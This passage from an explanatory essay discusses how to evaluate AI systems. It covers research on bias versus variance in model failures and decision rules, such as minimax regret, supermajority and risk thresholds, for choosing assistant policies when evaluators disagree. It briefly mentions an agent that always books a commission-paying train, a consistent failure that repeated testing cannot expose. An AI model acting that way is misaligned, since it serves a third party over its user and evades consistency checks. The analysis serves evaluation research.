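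Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI risk. The share of error due to variance grew as the models reasoned or acted for longer. This was true even among attempts at the same question, where longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions but slightly less consistently on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

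A large variance share doesn't mean a system is harmless. An agent that passes the coding test in only 10% of runs has an error of 0.9 and the same variance of 0.09, so its variance share is 10%. On a single pass-or-fail test, the share always equals the pass rate, so it rises automatically as the agent improves. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* similarly objects that a system with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent but could still pursue harmful goals. One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment.

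The finding about long reasoning has another possible explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one can, in which case the pattern would come from the questions rather than the models.

Evaluators can measure variance without knowing the right answer by repeating the task. They still have to check that the system isn't just indifferent between the results, which they can do with the small-improvement test. In the study, averaging E answers cut the variance to about 1/E of its original size but left the bias unchanged. Averaging can't help after an agent has already acted, for example by sending a payment.

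Hägele and colleagues write that bias, the systematic part of failure, "is only defined relative to a target". A science question has a correct answer to use as the target, but they had no target for open-ended safety questions and measured only how much the answers varied. An agent that books the commission-paying train every time has no variance, so repeating the task will never expose this failure.

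Hägele and colleagues also divide bias into two parts: the gap between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. They worry that in poorly specified tasks the second gap will dominate as models become more capable. If so, consistency tests will catch a shrinking share of the remaining failures.

### Rules for the undecided remainder

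When dominance gives no verdict, evaluators can use another rule, but each one adds a value judgement. Suppose they must choose how an assistant answers 1,000 questions about medicines:

| Policy | People helped | People harmed | Best if k is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answers | 900 | 6 | below 50 |
| Limited answers | 700 | 2 | 50 to 350 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | above 350 |

Here k is the number of people the assistant must help to make up for harming one, so a policy's utility is the number helped minus k times the number harmed. Ten evaluators set k at 20, 30, 40, 60, 100, 100, 160, 200, 400 and 500. Each policy is best for at least one evaluator, so none is dominated.

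*Minimax regret*, the rule that favoured the city hotel when nobody could toss a coin for Ana and Ben, picks limited answers here. They fall short of the best policy by at most 300, compared with 780 for refusal and 2,100 for full answers. (A worst-case rule like Γ-maximin would pick refusal, which never scores below 0.) These shortfalls are measured in units of one person helped. Changing the unit to one person harmed leaves every evaluator's ranking the same, but minimax regret then picks full answers, which fall short by at most 4.2, compared with 6 for limited answers. Unlike dominance, minimax regret therefore needs a common scale for different people's values.

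A *supermajority* rule needs no such scale. Seven of the ten evaluators prefer limited answers to full ones, and eight prefer limited answers to refusal. Limited answers win if the required majority is 70%, but at 80% the choice between full and limited answers is undecided. Someone has to set the threshold, decide who votes, and accept that strong and weak preferences count equally. With three options, requiring more than two-thirds also prevents cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Fewer than a third of voters could disagree with each of these results, so at least one voter would have to agree with all three, which is impossible if each voter ranks the options consistently.

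*Averaging over values* does take strength into account. The average k is 161, which gives limited answers a score of 378, refusal 0 and full answers −66. If the strictest evaluator raises their k from 500 to 5,000, the average rises to 611 and refusal wins, although the other nine evaluators haven't changed their minds. If one harm is the unit instead, the same change hardly matters and limited answers still win, so the choice of scale determines how much an extreme view affects the result.

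Using a *fixed risk threshold* means setting a limit on harm and then choosing the most helpful policy within it. A limit of six harmed people leads to full answers, a limit of three to limited answers, and a limit of one to refusal, so choosing the limit largely decides the policy.

Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, combines thresholds with averaging. Duffey simulates each policy many times, drawing both the circumstances and the values from probability distributions. A policy is admissible if its chance of breaking a rule and its average loss in the worst cases are both below set limits. The system then chooses the admissible policy with the highest expected utility. Someone therefore has to choose the limits and the weight given to each set of values. Duffey acknowledges the first choice, calling the limits "institutional decisions" and not objective truths.

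The paper's worked example keeps the values fixed and compares two policies over 20 steps. Conditions start normal, but at each step they have a 2% chance of turning bad permanently. In normal conditions, an aggressive policy earns 1.2 per step and a cautious one earns 1. In bad conditions, both lose 2 per step, and the aggressive policy also takes a one-time loss of 10. A total of −40 or less breaks the rule.

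| Policy | Average total | Chance of breaking the rule | Average loss in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 8.75 | 7.8% | 47.4 |
| Cautious | 8.87 | 2.0% | 37.6 |

The cautious policy does better on all three measures, so an evaluator can choose it without setting a threshold. It also second-order dominates the aggressive policy, because it has the higher average and does worse only in the best case, when conditions never turn bad. Every risk-averse evaluator would therefore choose it.

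The choice of threshold would matter if the aggressive policy earned 1.3 per step. Its average would rise to about 10.4, above the cautious policy's, while its chance of breaking the rule would stay at about 7.8%. A 5% limit on that chance would exclude the aggressive policy, while a 10% limit would allow it if it also met the limit on losses. Small changes to the rule matter too. If only totals of −41 or less broke the rule, the cautious policy's chance of breaking it would fall from 2% to zero, since its worst possible total is −40.

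Finally, the system can *refer the decision to people*. This may add information the evaluators lacked, but it doesn't remove the conflict between standards. Eckersley warns that people often overlook important ethical principles, and is particularly concerned about tools whose advice people are too slow to question. Duffey suggests including the human reviewers in the simulation to see whether their involvement reduces harm.

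Referral also requires deciding whom to ask and what the system should do while it waits. If ten raters each independently prefer A with probability 0.8, a system that asks for help whenever they would disagree will ask in about 89% of comparisons. Someone then has to decide which of those comparisons are important enough to interrupt a person for.
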